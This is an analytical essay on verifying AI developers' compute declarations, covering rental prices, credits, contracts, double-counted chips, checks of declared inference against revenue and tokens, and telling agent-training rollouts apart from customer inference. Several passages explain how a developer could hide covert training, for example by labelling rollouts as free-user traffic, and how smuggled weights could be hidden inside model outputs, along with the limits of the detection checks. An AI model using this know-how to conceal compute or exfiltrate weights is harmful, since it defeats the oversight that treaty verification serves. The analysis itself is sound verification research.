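Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Smooth growth would mean a spending rate of $4 billion a year at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI uses $3.58 billion because it thinks the growth probably came later in 2025. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that gives 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The spending rate and the price contribute about equally to the uncertainty, since the top of each range is roughly 1.65 times the bottom.

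### What an hour costs

Rental prices have changed a lot in three years. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. In the August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey, all the main Nvidia chips rented for between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour. SpaceX charged far more when it rented out parts of Colossus in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, and Google $920 million a month for about 110,000.

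| Rental | Price per GPU-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, August 2025 survey | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| H200, same survey | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| GB200, same survey | $3.30 | $1.30 |
| GB300, same survey | $3.96 | $1.57 |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, terms of June 2026 | $5.27 | About $3.30 |
| Google from SpaceX, from October 2026 | $11.46 | About $4.50 |

Google appears to pay more than twice as much as Anthropic per GPU, but much of that difference comes from the chips. Google's are presumably all Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e:

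$920 million × 12 ÷ (280,000 × 8,760) ≈ $4.50

Anthropic's include the 200,000 older Hoppers at Colossus 1. The $3.30 figure assumes that all the chips beyond Colossus 1 are Blackwells.

Even so, both prices are at least twice the survey's. Techstrong.it reported that Google's fee also covers central processors, memory and other infrastructure. Ordinary GPU rentals usually include some of that too, so scarcity and flexible terms probably explain more of the gap. Anthropic told investors that it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

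Suppose an analyst knew only that Google was paying $920 million a month and assumed a price of $1.45, the middle of the survey range. The formula would give 870,000 H100e, about three times the real number, and the extra 590,000 would look like compute that Google had failed to declare. Assuming too high a price would hide chips, because a developer that had negotiated a rate of $1.00 would have 45% more compute than the formula gives at $1.45.

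### Compute paid for with credits and shares

A cloud credit is a prepaid balance that a customer can spend only on the provider's services. A cloud company might give a developer $1 billion of credits in return for shares. At $1.45 an hour, the credits would rent about 79,000 H100e for a year, and the developer would spend no cash as it used them. An analyst working from reported cash spending would miss those chips, so the compute expense in the income statement is a safer starting point.

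Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers include several other ways to settle bills without paying cash. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes $6.2 billion of interest-free loans from Amazon. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to be repaid by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Anthropic's cash receipts from Amazon would then be lower than its sales to Amazon, so anyone using those receipts to estimate how much customer inference Anthropic had done would underestimate it. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it a credit line to pay the rent. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Broadcom's potential financing at $42 billion.

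Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An analyst who subtracted the investments from the purchases would count only half of the compute. Customers can also receive shares in their suppliers. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 GW of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

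These deals make the true cost of compute hard to work out, but the chip count can still be accurate. Dividing the full bill by the full contract price gives the right number of hours, however much the supplier returns in shares. Using a market price instead can give the wrong number, because a supplier that is also giving or getting shares may not charge the market price.

Amazon's financing agreement with Anthropic could help an investigator trace rented compute. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each available when Anthropic reaches a compute-capacity milestone under the companies' commercial agreements. If Anthropic draws an installment, that is evidence that Amazon has delivered a certain amount of capacity, but an outsider would still need to know how much each milestone requires.

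### Contracts for capacity that does not exist yet

Most of the money in announced cloud deals is due in later years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments as $900.9 billion, based on a 10 November 2026 amendment to its share-sale filing. At $1.45 an hour, that would rent 71 million H100e for a year, more than three times as many as vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But only $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026.

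The contracts also differ in how firm they are. The table combines Zinner's account of the original filing with the updated minimums in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
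| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, price and deployment |

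Anthropic leaves the last row out of its total and describes a large part of that total as uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of the 2 November filing, reports that about $213.8 billion of the total either depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or came with a right to terminate. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by September 2027.

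Suppliers' order books have the same problem. Nscale, a young cloud company that has contracts with Anthropic and Microsoft, reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted business in September 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that only $2.6 billion of it was active. An investigator who counted the rest as installed chips would be including data centres that Nscale had not yet built.

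A payment doesn't prove that the developer used any chips either. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums even if it uses less capacity than it expected. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay extra to cover any shortfall, subject to certain exceptions. A $1 billion shortfall payment would buy no computing, but the formula would convert it into 79,000 H100e for a year. The investigator therefore needs usage records as well as invoices, or should at least ask for shortfall payments to be listed separately.

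### Chips on two lists

The owner of a rented chip and its tenants may all include it in their published capacity. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus by mid-2026. Adding that whole fleet to Anthropic's would double-count the roughly 280,000 H100e that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1. Starting in October, Google's contract reduces the capacity left for SpaceX by another 280,000 H100e, though SpaceX was still adding chips.

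Some chips are rented out more than once. Microsoft is almost certainly the customer that brought in 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft also rents out computers. If Microsoft rented a chip from CoreWeave and let an AI developer use it, all three companies could list that chip. Assigning each chip to its final user, only for the period when that user could run work on it, avoids double counting.

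A chip that appears on no list is a bigger concern for an inspector looking for hidden training. A cloud provider could report that it had rented out a hall of 10,000 chips, while the customer reported that it hadn't taken delivery yet. Both could be honest during the first weeks of a contract, when capacity arrives in stages. An inspector who compared only the two companies' totals could not see the gap, but lists of serial numbers and handover dates from both companies would reveal it.

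### Models that a cloud partner runs

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly from the developers or through a cloud company that hosts them. The hosted versions also need chips, which the two developers account for differently.

| | OpenAI's models hosted by Microsoft, before 2026 | Anthropic's models hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the compute | Microsoft | Anthropic |
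| Who books the revenue | OpenAI books its 20% share | Anthropic books all of it, then pays the host a share |
| Who controls the chips | Probably Microsoft | Probably the host |
| Size compared with the developer's compute | Up to about 25% | About 10% |

Epoch AI follows each developer's own accounting, so it excludes Microsoft's chips from its estimate for OpenAI but includes the hosts' chips in its estimate for Anthropic. Including Microsoft's chips could add as many as 435,000 H100e to OpenAI's total. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts, which strengthens the case for excluding those chips.

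The 10% figure for Anthropic is a rough inference. Anthropic reportedly paid its hosts $360 million in 2025, equal to half of its gross margin on these sales. If the margin was 40% to 80% of revenue, the hosts got 20% to 40% of revenue, so the sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, and then adjusts for research having used most of Anthropic's compute. With sales of $1.8 billion, the hosted share would be nearly 20%.

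The choice also affects revenue, which investigators may want to use to check declared inference. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, although a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. According to Cape Fear Advisors, investors had raised OpenAI's number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners.

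When looking for covert training, who controls the chips matters more than who earns revenue from them. If Amazon runs a group of chips only to serve Claude, Anthropic may be unable to switch them to reinforcement learning, in which case they shouldn't count as compute it could divert. The declared workloads then have to exclude the work done on those chips. If Anthropic's declared inference included customers served by cloud hosts but the estimate of its compute left out the hosts' chips, the declared work would appear to need more compute than Anthropic had, and the mismatch could hide a real residual of 10%.

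### Matching the two sides of a contract

Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose when a single customer brings in at least 10% of its revenue for the year, though it can withhold the customer's name. These disclosures are quite revealing for small cloud providers. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue, with 45% coming from one customer and 20% from another. Epoch AI concludes that these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. OpenAI was therefore paying CoreWeave about $1.6 billion a year, enough to rent 114,000 to 140,000 H100e at the survey's prices.

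No other customer accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, so Meta can't have been paying it more than about $800 million a year in early 2026. Meta's contract is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year, so at most a third of it was running. An analyst who relied on the announcement would have credited Meta with at least three times as much compute from CoreWeave as it was renting.

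The same rule reveals much less about large suppliers. Oracle had $67.4 billion of revenue in its 2026 financial year, so it could rent about 500,000 H100e to one developer without passing the 10% threshold. Oracle also publishes its remaining performance obligations, the revenue it has contracted for but not yet earned. These stood at $664 billion at the end of August 2026, almost ten times a year's revenue. The figure combines all of Oracle's customers, so on its own it only sets an upper limit on what any one of them has promised. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum would make up 19% of it. The backlog is compatible with that minimum, but it would also be compatible with many false figures.

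In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia gave no percentage, so the disclosure confirms little more than that OpenAI was a very large cloud tenant.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press, are more specific. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That is nearly $17 billion, more than the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing from all its suppliers. Either some of the Microsoft money paid for something else, or the reported cloud total is too low. Converting the Microsoft payments directly into a number of chips could therefore overestimate how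 many OpenAI uses.

The best match so far is between Anthropic and SpaceX. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.03 billion. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter without naming the supplier. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified Customer B as Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. SpaceX's figure also fits the contract, since it averages $1.68 billion a month, between the $1.25 billion agreed by June and the $3.1 billion Anthropic expects to pay from December, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

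With both sides of the deal, an investigator can also test the price. The quarter had 2,208 hours.

| Assumed price per H100e-hour | Average compute rented from SpaceX |
|---|---|
| $1.45 (middle of the 2025 survey) | 1.57 million H100e |
| $3.30 (Anthropic's June terms) | 690,000 H100e |
| $4.50 (Google's contract) | 506,000 H100e |

The estimate in the first row is more than the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX had in total around the middle of the year, and SpaceX was training its own models on some of those, so the survey price can't be right for this contract. Anthropic's bill alone is consistent with anything from half a million to 1.6 million H100e, but SpaceX's chip count rules out the top of that range.

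This worked because SpaceX has few customers for its computing and had published the contract terms in June, when it was preparing to sell shares. It hasn't named Anthropic in a filing since. Other suppliers disclose less. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but didn't mention it in its filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a company that leases chips to Anthropic, but its filing referred only to "a customer", which its press release named. Google and Amazon have two of the largest contracts, but their accounts don't list the sums separately from backlogs of hundreds of billions of dollars.

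None of these figures is precise enough to reveal a single training run. Anthropic, for example, rounded its short-term compute to the nearest $100 million, which is about what the 8,000 H100-years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at $1.45 per H100-hour.

The suppliers could trace rented compute much better, since they hold the invoices and know when each customer's machines were switched on. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. It is less clear whether they would volunteer what they know. All three compete with Anthropic, which gives them a reason to report a violation, but they also own shares in it and would lose money if a scandal cut its value. An auditor should therefore ask both the supplier and the customer for invoices and delivery records, and not treat the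 supplier's word as fully independent.

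## Checking declared inference against revenue, tokens and prices

All four routes so far estimate how much compute a developer had. The declared uses need checking too, and outsiders can test declared inference better than most, because customers pay for it and developers publish their prices. Two divisions give a rough idea of how many chips the customers needed:

tokens = revenue ÷ average price per token

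chip-hours = tokens ÷ tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a developer earns $100 million in a month at an average of $5 per million tokens, and each H100 handles 10 million tokens an hour. The developer sold 20 trillion tokens, which took 2 million H100-hours, or about 2,740 H100s running all month. If it had declared 5,000 H100s for inference, an investigator would want to know what the other 2,260 were used for.

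The investigator should worry mainly about overstated inference, because it shrinks the residual, while understated inference would enlarge it. The investigator should therefore estimate the most compute that customers could plausibly have needed and compare the declaration with that ceiling. A declaration that is far too low matters only if customers needed more chips than the developer says it has, in which case chips missing from the account are probably serving some of those customers.

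### One day at DeepSeek

In early 2025 DeepSeek published almost all the data needed for this calculation for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. According to the translation in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models read 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the software could reuse stored results because the model had already processed the same text, such as the earlier part of a long chat. DeepSeek charges less for these cached tokens. The table uses the R1 prices listed in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

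| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue if all were billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |

The total revenue is about $562,000. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 GPUs. Over 24 hours that is 43,536 GPU-hours, which cost $87,072 at DeepSeek's price of $2 each. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported the result as a profit margin of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. Margin is usually profit divided by revenue, which here is 85%.

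DeepSeek also gave its throughput, so the second division can be tested. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the company's text, gives an average of 73,700 input tokens a second for a server reading prompts and 14,800 output tokens a second for one writing answers. Multiplying each rate by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the daily tokens per server.

reading: 608 billion ÷ 73,700 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 95 servers

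writing: 168 billion ÷ 14,800 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 131 servers

The sum is 227 servers, almost exactly what DeepSeek declared. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek probably calculated the throughput from the same totals. But DeepSeek had released the weights of both models, so a sceptic could run them and measure the throughput independently, which nobody outside the developer can do with a closed model.

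Theoretical estimates of GPU use are a poor substitute for measurements here. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, processing the 434 billion uncached tokens took about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 10% of what the GPUs could have done at their 8-bit peak. An analyst who assumed 40% utilisation would have concluded that DeepSeek needed about 470 GPUs and treated the other 1,340 as suspicious.

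The revenue figure is also hypothetical. According to Analytics Vidhya, DeepSeek earned less because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and prices were lower at night. If actual revenue was a quarter of the theoretical figure, an analyst who divided the actual revenue by R1's prices would have found only enough customer use to account for about 450 GPUs.

DeepSeek's account also shows why peak capacity is a bad measure of inference. The service used 278 servers at its busiest, and DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training when demand fell at night. If it had declared 278 servers around the clock, it would have overstated inference by 9,840 GPU-hours a day. Over 15 days, those hours would be enough to repeat all of the reinforcement learning and data preparation for R1. A declaration should therefore give hours used, not the number of chips set aside for customers.

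### From revenue to tokens

Free users are the biggest problem for the first division, because they use compute but bring in no revenue. Subscriptions are nearly as much of a problem. One subscriber might pay $200 a month and run a coding agent all day, using tokens that would cost $2,000 at list prices, while another pays the same and hardly logs in.

Even customers who pay by the token don't all pay the same price per token. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reports that output costs five times as much as input on Anthropic's Opus models and six times as much on OpenAI's Sol and Luna. Cached input is cheaper than other input, and developers commonly halve their prices for batch jobs, which can wait several hours. An analyst who ignored caching at DeepSeek would have assumed an average price of $0.91 per million tokens instead of the true $0.72, and so would have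 undercounted the tokens by a fifth.

PitchBook says that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers. A developer selling at those prices needs a lot of chips for each dollar of revenue, so it would look suspicious next to a more profitable rival.

Most of these problems make the estimate too low, which creates false alarms and gives a cheating developer good excuses. Hidden reasoning is perhaps the best excuse, because many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the user never sees in full. Customers who pay by the token normally pay for this reasoning as output, so it shows up in revenue. Reasoning for free users and subscribers doesn't, so a developer could claim that its model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question when it wrote 2,000.

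Token use can also rise sharply without any new customers. According to R&D World, the research firm Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If a tenth of a chatbot's tasks moved to agents that used 20 times as many tokens, total use would almost triple.

### From tokens to chips

The number of tokens a chip can produce depends on how slowly the developer is willing to deliver them to each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of AI chips, explain that a chip handling many requests together produces more tokens in total, but each user receives them more slowly. DeepSeek's users each got 20 to 22 tokens a second, while each GPU generating answers produced 1,850 a second, so it was working on nearly 90 answers at once. A developer that gave every user 100 tokens a second would have to serve far fewer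 users at once on each chip. An investigator can check the speed users get by using the product and timing it.

Long documents also reduce throughput. To write each new token, the chip must fetch stored data about all the preceding text, which averaged 4,989 tokens at DeepSeek. A coding agent that has read 50,000 tokens of files needs about ten times as much stored data, which takes up memory that could serve other users.

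DeepSeek's models contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that spreading the experts over more servers raises the output of each server. An inspector who tested such a model on a single machine would underestimate its throughput per server and so accept too many chips as necessary for the declared inference.

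Outdated measurements have the same effect, and throughput figures go out of date quickly. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report a hundredfold improvement in 26 days after the release of DeepSeek's V4. This case is extreme because outside engineers were starting from scratch with a new model, whereas a developer would normally tune its own software before launch. But models also change quickly. In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so a throughput figure from the spring would be a poor guide to throughput in the autumn.

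Gartner expects providers' cost of serving a trillion-parameter model to fall by over 90% between 2025 and 2030, and expects them to keep much of the saving. A steady 90% fall over five years is 37% a year. If the whole fall came from using fewer chip-hours per token, an analyst using a year-old ratio of chips to revenue would allow nearly 60% too many chips.

But part of the saving will come from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change the number of H100e-hours. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost for a large cloud company to own and run an H100 at $1.17 an hour in July 2026, and a GB200 at $1.86. The GB200 costs $0.74 per H100e-hour, 37% less than the H100, so a developer's serving costs could fall by more than a third just from changing chips.

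### An estimate for Anthropic

*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. The next step requires the average price per million tokens, which most investors had hoped to learn, according to 22V Research (2026). Without a token volume from Anthropic, an outsider has to assume a price. If Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 if they were cached, and $25 per million output tokens, the average with DeepSeek's mix of tokens would be about $7.35. Coding agents constantly reread the same files, so their mix might be more like 90% cached input, 8% other input and 2% output, for an average of $1.35 at the same prices. The table shows how many H100e Anthropic would have needed, on average over the six months, to earn its revenue under different assumptions.

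| Assumptions | Tokens sold | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's mix and throughput | 2.2 quadrillion | 29,000 |
| Agent mix, with DeepSeek's throughput for each type of token | 12 quadrillion | 24,000 |
| Agent mix, with DeepSeek's average throughput for all tokens | 12 quadrillion | 156,000 |
| DeepSeek's mix, with ten times the chip time per token | 2.2 quadrillion | 286,000 |
| The same, with customers paying half the assumed prices | 4.4 quadrillion | 572,000 |

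The agent mix raises the number of tokens more than fivefold but barely changes the number of chips, because most of the extra tokens are cached and need very little computation. The second row counts that computation as zero, which is slightly too low. In the third row, the analyst updates the mix in the first division but forgets to update it in the second. This makes the estimate more than six times too high, an error that would help someone who is cheating.

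Model size has the largest effect on chip time, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. A model with 370 billion active parameters would need about ten times the chip time if everything else stayed the same. Newer chips and better software would reduce the chip time needed.

Anthropic reportedly spent less than a third of its $8.945 billion compute bill on serving customers, or at most $2.98 billion. That would pay for an average of 473,000 H100e at $1.45 an hour, 352,000 at $1.95 or 208,000 at $3.30. All three are within the range in the table, so the declaration is plausible. But Anthropic could have declared much more inference at most of these prices and still been within the range.

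An analyst can work from profit margins instead of tokens, but this is no safer. A few months before the filing, PitchBook (2026) inferred from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, which would put the cost of providing the service at about 56% of revenue. According to Sacra, revenue that quarter was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, so Anthropic's entire compute bill was only 48% of revenue. Gross margin also reflects costs other than compute, but an investigator who relied on the 44% estimate could still have accepted a claim that nearly every chip was used to serve customers, when most were used for research.

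### The declared splits

Only two of the leading developers' splits are known in any detail, and both are mainly in dollars. One comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October share-sale filing. According to its cover, the information is incomplete and may change, and the company had filed Amendment No. 3 by 17 November. Downing describes the share for serving customers as estimated.

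Inference may account for a third of a developer's compute spending but a very different share of its compute hours. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on inference and $6 billion on research. If it runs inference on chips that cost $3.30 per H100e-hour and research on chips that cost $1.45, inference takes 18% of the hours. If the prices are reversed, inference takes 53%. Anthropic pays very different prices for its compute, since about half of its compute expense in the third quarter of 2026 was for costlier short-term capacity.

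Those prices also distort comparisons over time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and a return to an operating loss. The ratio of revenue to compute expense fell to 1.72. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on the short-term capacity, so the lower ratio may not mean that more compute had gone to something other than customers.

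OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. The split is based on reported figures, not a filing. Half of OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill puts its inference spending at about $8.2 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. By these figures, OpenAI received about $1.60 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference, while Anthropic received at least $5.50 in the first half of 2026.

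If an analyst checked OpenAI using Anthropic's ratio of inference spending to revenue, OpenAI's revenue would account for only $2.4 billion of its inference spending, leaving $5.8 billion unexplained. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that is enough to rent about 390,000 H100e for the year, which could complete nearly 50 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The obvious explanation for the gap is that most of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing.

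The explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm. At DeepSeek's throughput, 390,000 H100e could process about 165,000 tokens per user per day, roughly the length of a long novel and far more than the average user chats. If OpenAI's models needed ten times as much chip time per token, the figure would be 16,500, which is much more plausible because it includes hidden reasoning and reprocessing the conversation. Generating images and video also takes compute. To rule out a false claim, an investigator would have to know how much of the work was of each kind.

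### Public token counts

Some developers publish token totals, which might replace the first division, though the totals differ in what they cover. Alphabet told investors in October 2025 that Google was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, across its own products and its customers' use of its models. Customers using its programming interface (API) directly accounted for 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, a little under a quarter of the total. OpenAI said in the same month that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, a figure that excludes ChatGPT.

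Neither company said how many of the tokens were input, cached or output, or which models processed them. Processing Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens at DeepSeek's average throughput would take only about 100,000 H100e, or 3% of the 3.42 million that Epoch AI estimates Google had running at the end of 2025. Google could easily need several times more for its larger models, or less if small models handled most of the tokens. A token count helps check a declaration only if the developer breaks it down by model and token type.

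### Asking the customers

Customers hold records that the developer doesn't control. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $100,000. An inspector could pick a hundred of them at random, ask for their bills, and compare the tokens on those bills with the developer's log. To fake this revenue, a developer would need outside companies to pay it, perhaps with money it had secretly given them, and its financial auditors would have a good chance of noticing.

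Free users have no bills to compare with declared inference, so a developer that wanted to pass off training as inference would do best to attribute the training to free users. The larger its free service, the more training it could hide. An inspector could ask for the number of free requests each day and compare it with independent estimates of visits to the website and app. That would limit how many requests the developer could invent, but it wouldn't show how much computing each one used.

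## Telling agent training apart from customer inference

If a developer records a million H100e-hours of agent training rollouts as answers to free users, the accounts still balance. An investigator has to examine the workloads themselves to find the false label.

### Why a rollout looks like a customer's request

A chip does the same work in a training rollout as in a customer's coding session. A developer can run both on the same chips with the same software, and they draw similar power. The weight updates in training also use much the same arithmetic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that training and inference both consist almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which account for over 90% of a language model's FLOP.

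Agent training differs from customer inference after the rollout, when a grader scores the rollout and the training software updates the weights. If the grader is another model, the scoring is inference too. In the example run, generation took four fifths of the chip time, and all of it would look like inference to someone who examined the chips one at a time.

Model updates can help distinguish agent training from customer inference. The model that generates rollouts changes after every update, perhaps a thousand times in one run, whereas customers normally use a fixed version until the developer releases another. Rollouts also tend to repeat tasks, because the training software needs several attempts at each one, but a developer testing a finished model often repeats tasks as well.

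### Work that fits more than one label

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that extra inference compute could go to outside customers or into a more complex training programme within the lab. Some work can serve both purposes, and the developer may not decide how to use the results until after the work is finished.

| Work | Ordinary purpose | When it contributes to agent training |
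|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents | Staff use them to write software | They write or run the training code, or the developer trains on their sessions |
| Evaluations | The developer tests a model before release | The developer uses the scored attempts to update the weights |
| Synthetic data (text a model writes for training) | It teaches a permitted narrow skill | It shows a model how to act as an agent |
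| Customer traffic | The customer asked for the answer and received it | The developer later trains on the conversation |

Evaluations are probably the hardest to classify. A test of 500 software tasks with 16 attempts at each produces 8,000 scored attempts, which are the input that training software uses. If the developer runs the test on Monday and trains on the attempts on Friday, the log entry recording Monday's run as an evaluation was accurate when written. An auditor would have to trace the data to discover that it was later used for training.

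Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference covers rollouts, evaluations and internal coding agents. When an internal agent starts its own research jobs, the log would include a pointer to each job, because generating the agent's own tokens may take little compute while the experiments it launches take a lot.

Developers can run large amounts of inference to produce synthetic data for training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* mentions suggestions that OpenAI may have trained o3 using many runs of o1. A log that recorded only chip activity would list those runs as inference.

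Customer traffic is hard to classify because the same compute can count as both customer inference and agent training. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, 19% of compute only serves customers, and another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company then trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing them. Nearly a tenth of customer inference therefore also contributes to research. If the same proportion applied to the developer with 3 million H100e-hours of declared inference, almost 300,000 of those hours would belong under both headings.

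Some business customers buy access on zero-retention terms, so the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or a bank may have good reasons to insist on this. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log for such traffic would still show the account, the model, the number of tokens and the GPU-hours, but not a transcript. An auditor couldn't read the conversation to see whether it looked like a training task, or rerun the prompt to check that the model gives the same answer. The account holder could still confirm the bill, so an auditor should ask for this more often when there is no transcript.

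### Matching bills and re-running outputs

Comparing the log with customers' bills can expose false labels if the auditor draws log entries at random, in proportion to their chip-hours. If a tenth of the logged hours are false, a sample of 100 entries will almost certainly include at least one false entry:

chance of missing them all = 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 38,000

If 1% of the hours are false, an auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen entries has a 37% chance of finding no false ones. Checking about 300 entries lowers that chance to below 5%.

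This check can't cover free users or staff. The bills also confirm only the number of tokens, not the compute used to process them. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could describe a workload's inputs and outputs correctly while overstating the compute it used.

A verifier can also rerun the declared model on a logged prompt and compare the answers. They may differ even if the model is the same, because the software picks each token partly at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes fixing the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. The verifier can then calculate how likely the declared model was to produce each logged token with that seed, and flag the unlikely ones.

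The method was originally designed to stop a thief from smuggling a model's weights out inside its answers. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the outputs to carry stolen data without detection, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. At that limit, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

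Even a false-positive rate that low would produce regular false alarms at a large service. Suppose the rate applies to each token, and an inspector checks one in a million of the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's models generated in a day. That is 168,000 tokens, which would produce about 17 false alarms. The method also flags ordinary software bugs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* warns that treating every technical fault as a deliberate violation would quickly destroy a treaty, while dismissing every mismatch as a fault would give cheats an excuse. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on how each side must respond to one.

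A match shows that the declared model produced the output from the logged input, but not who sent the input or why. Suppose a developer has labelled 10 million rollouts as customer requests, and an inspector samples one request in a million. The sample should contain about 10 rollouts, and the chance that it contains none is 1 in 22,000. But if those rollouts came from the declared model, they would all match. The check becomes useful only once training has changed the weights enough for the outputs to stop matching, and only if the developer can't keep updating the list of registered models.

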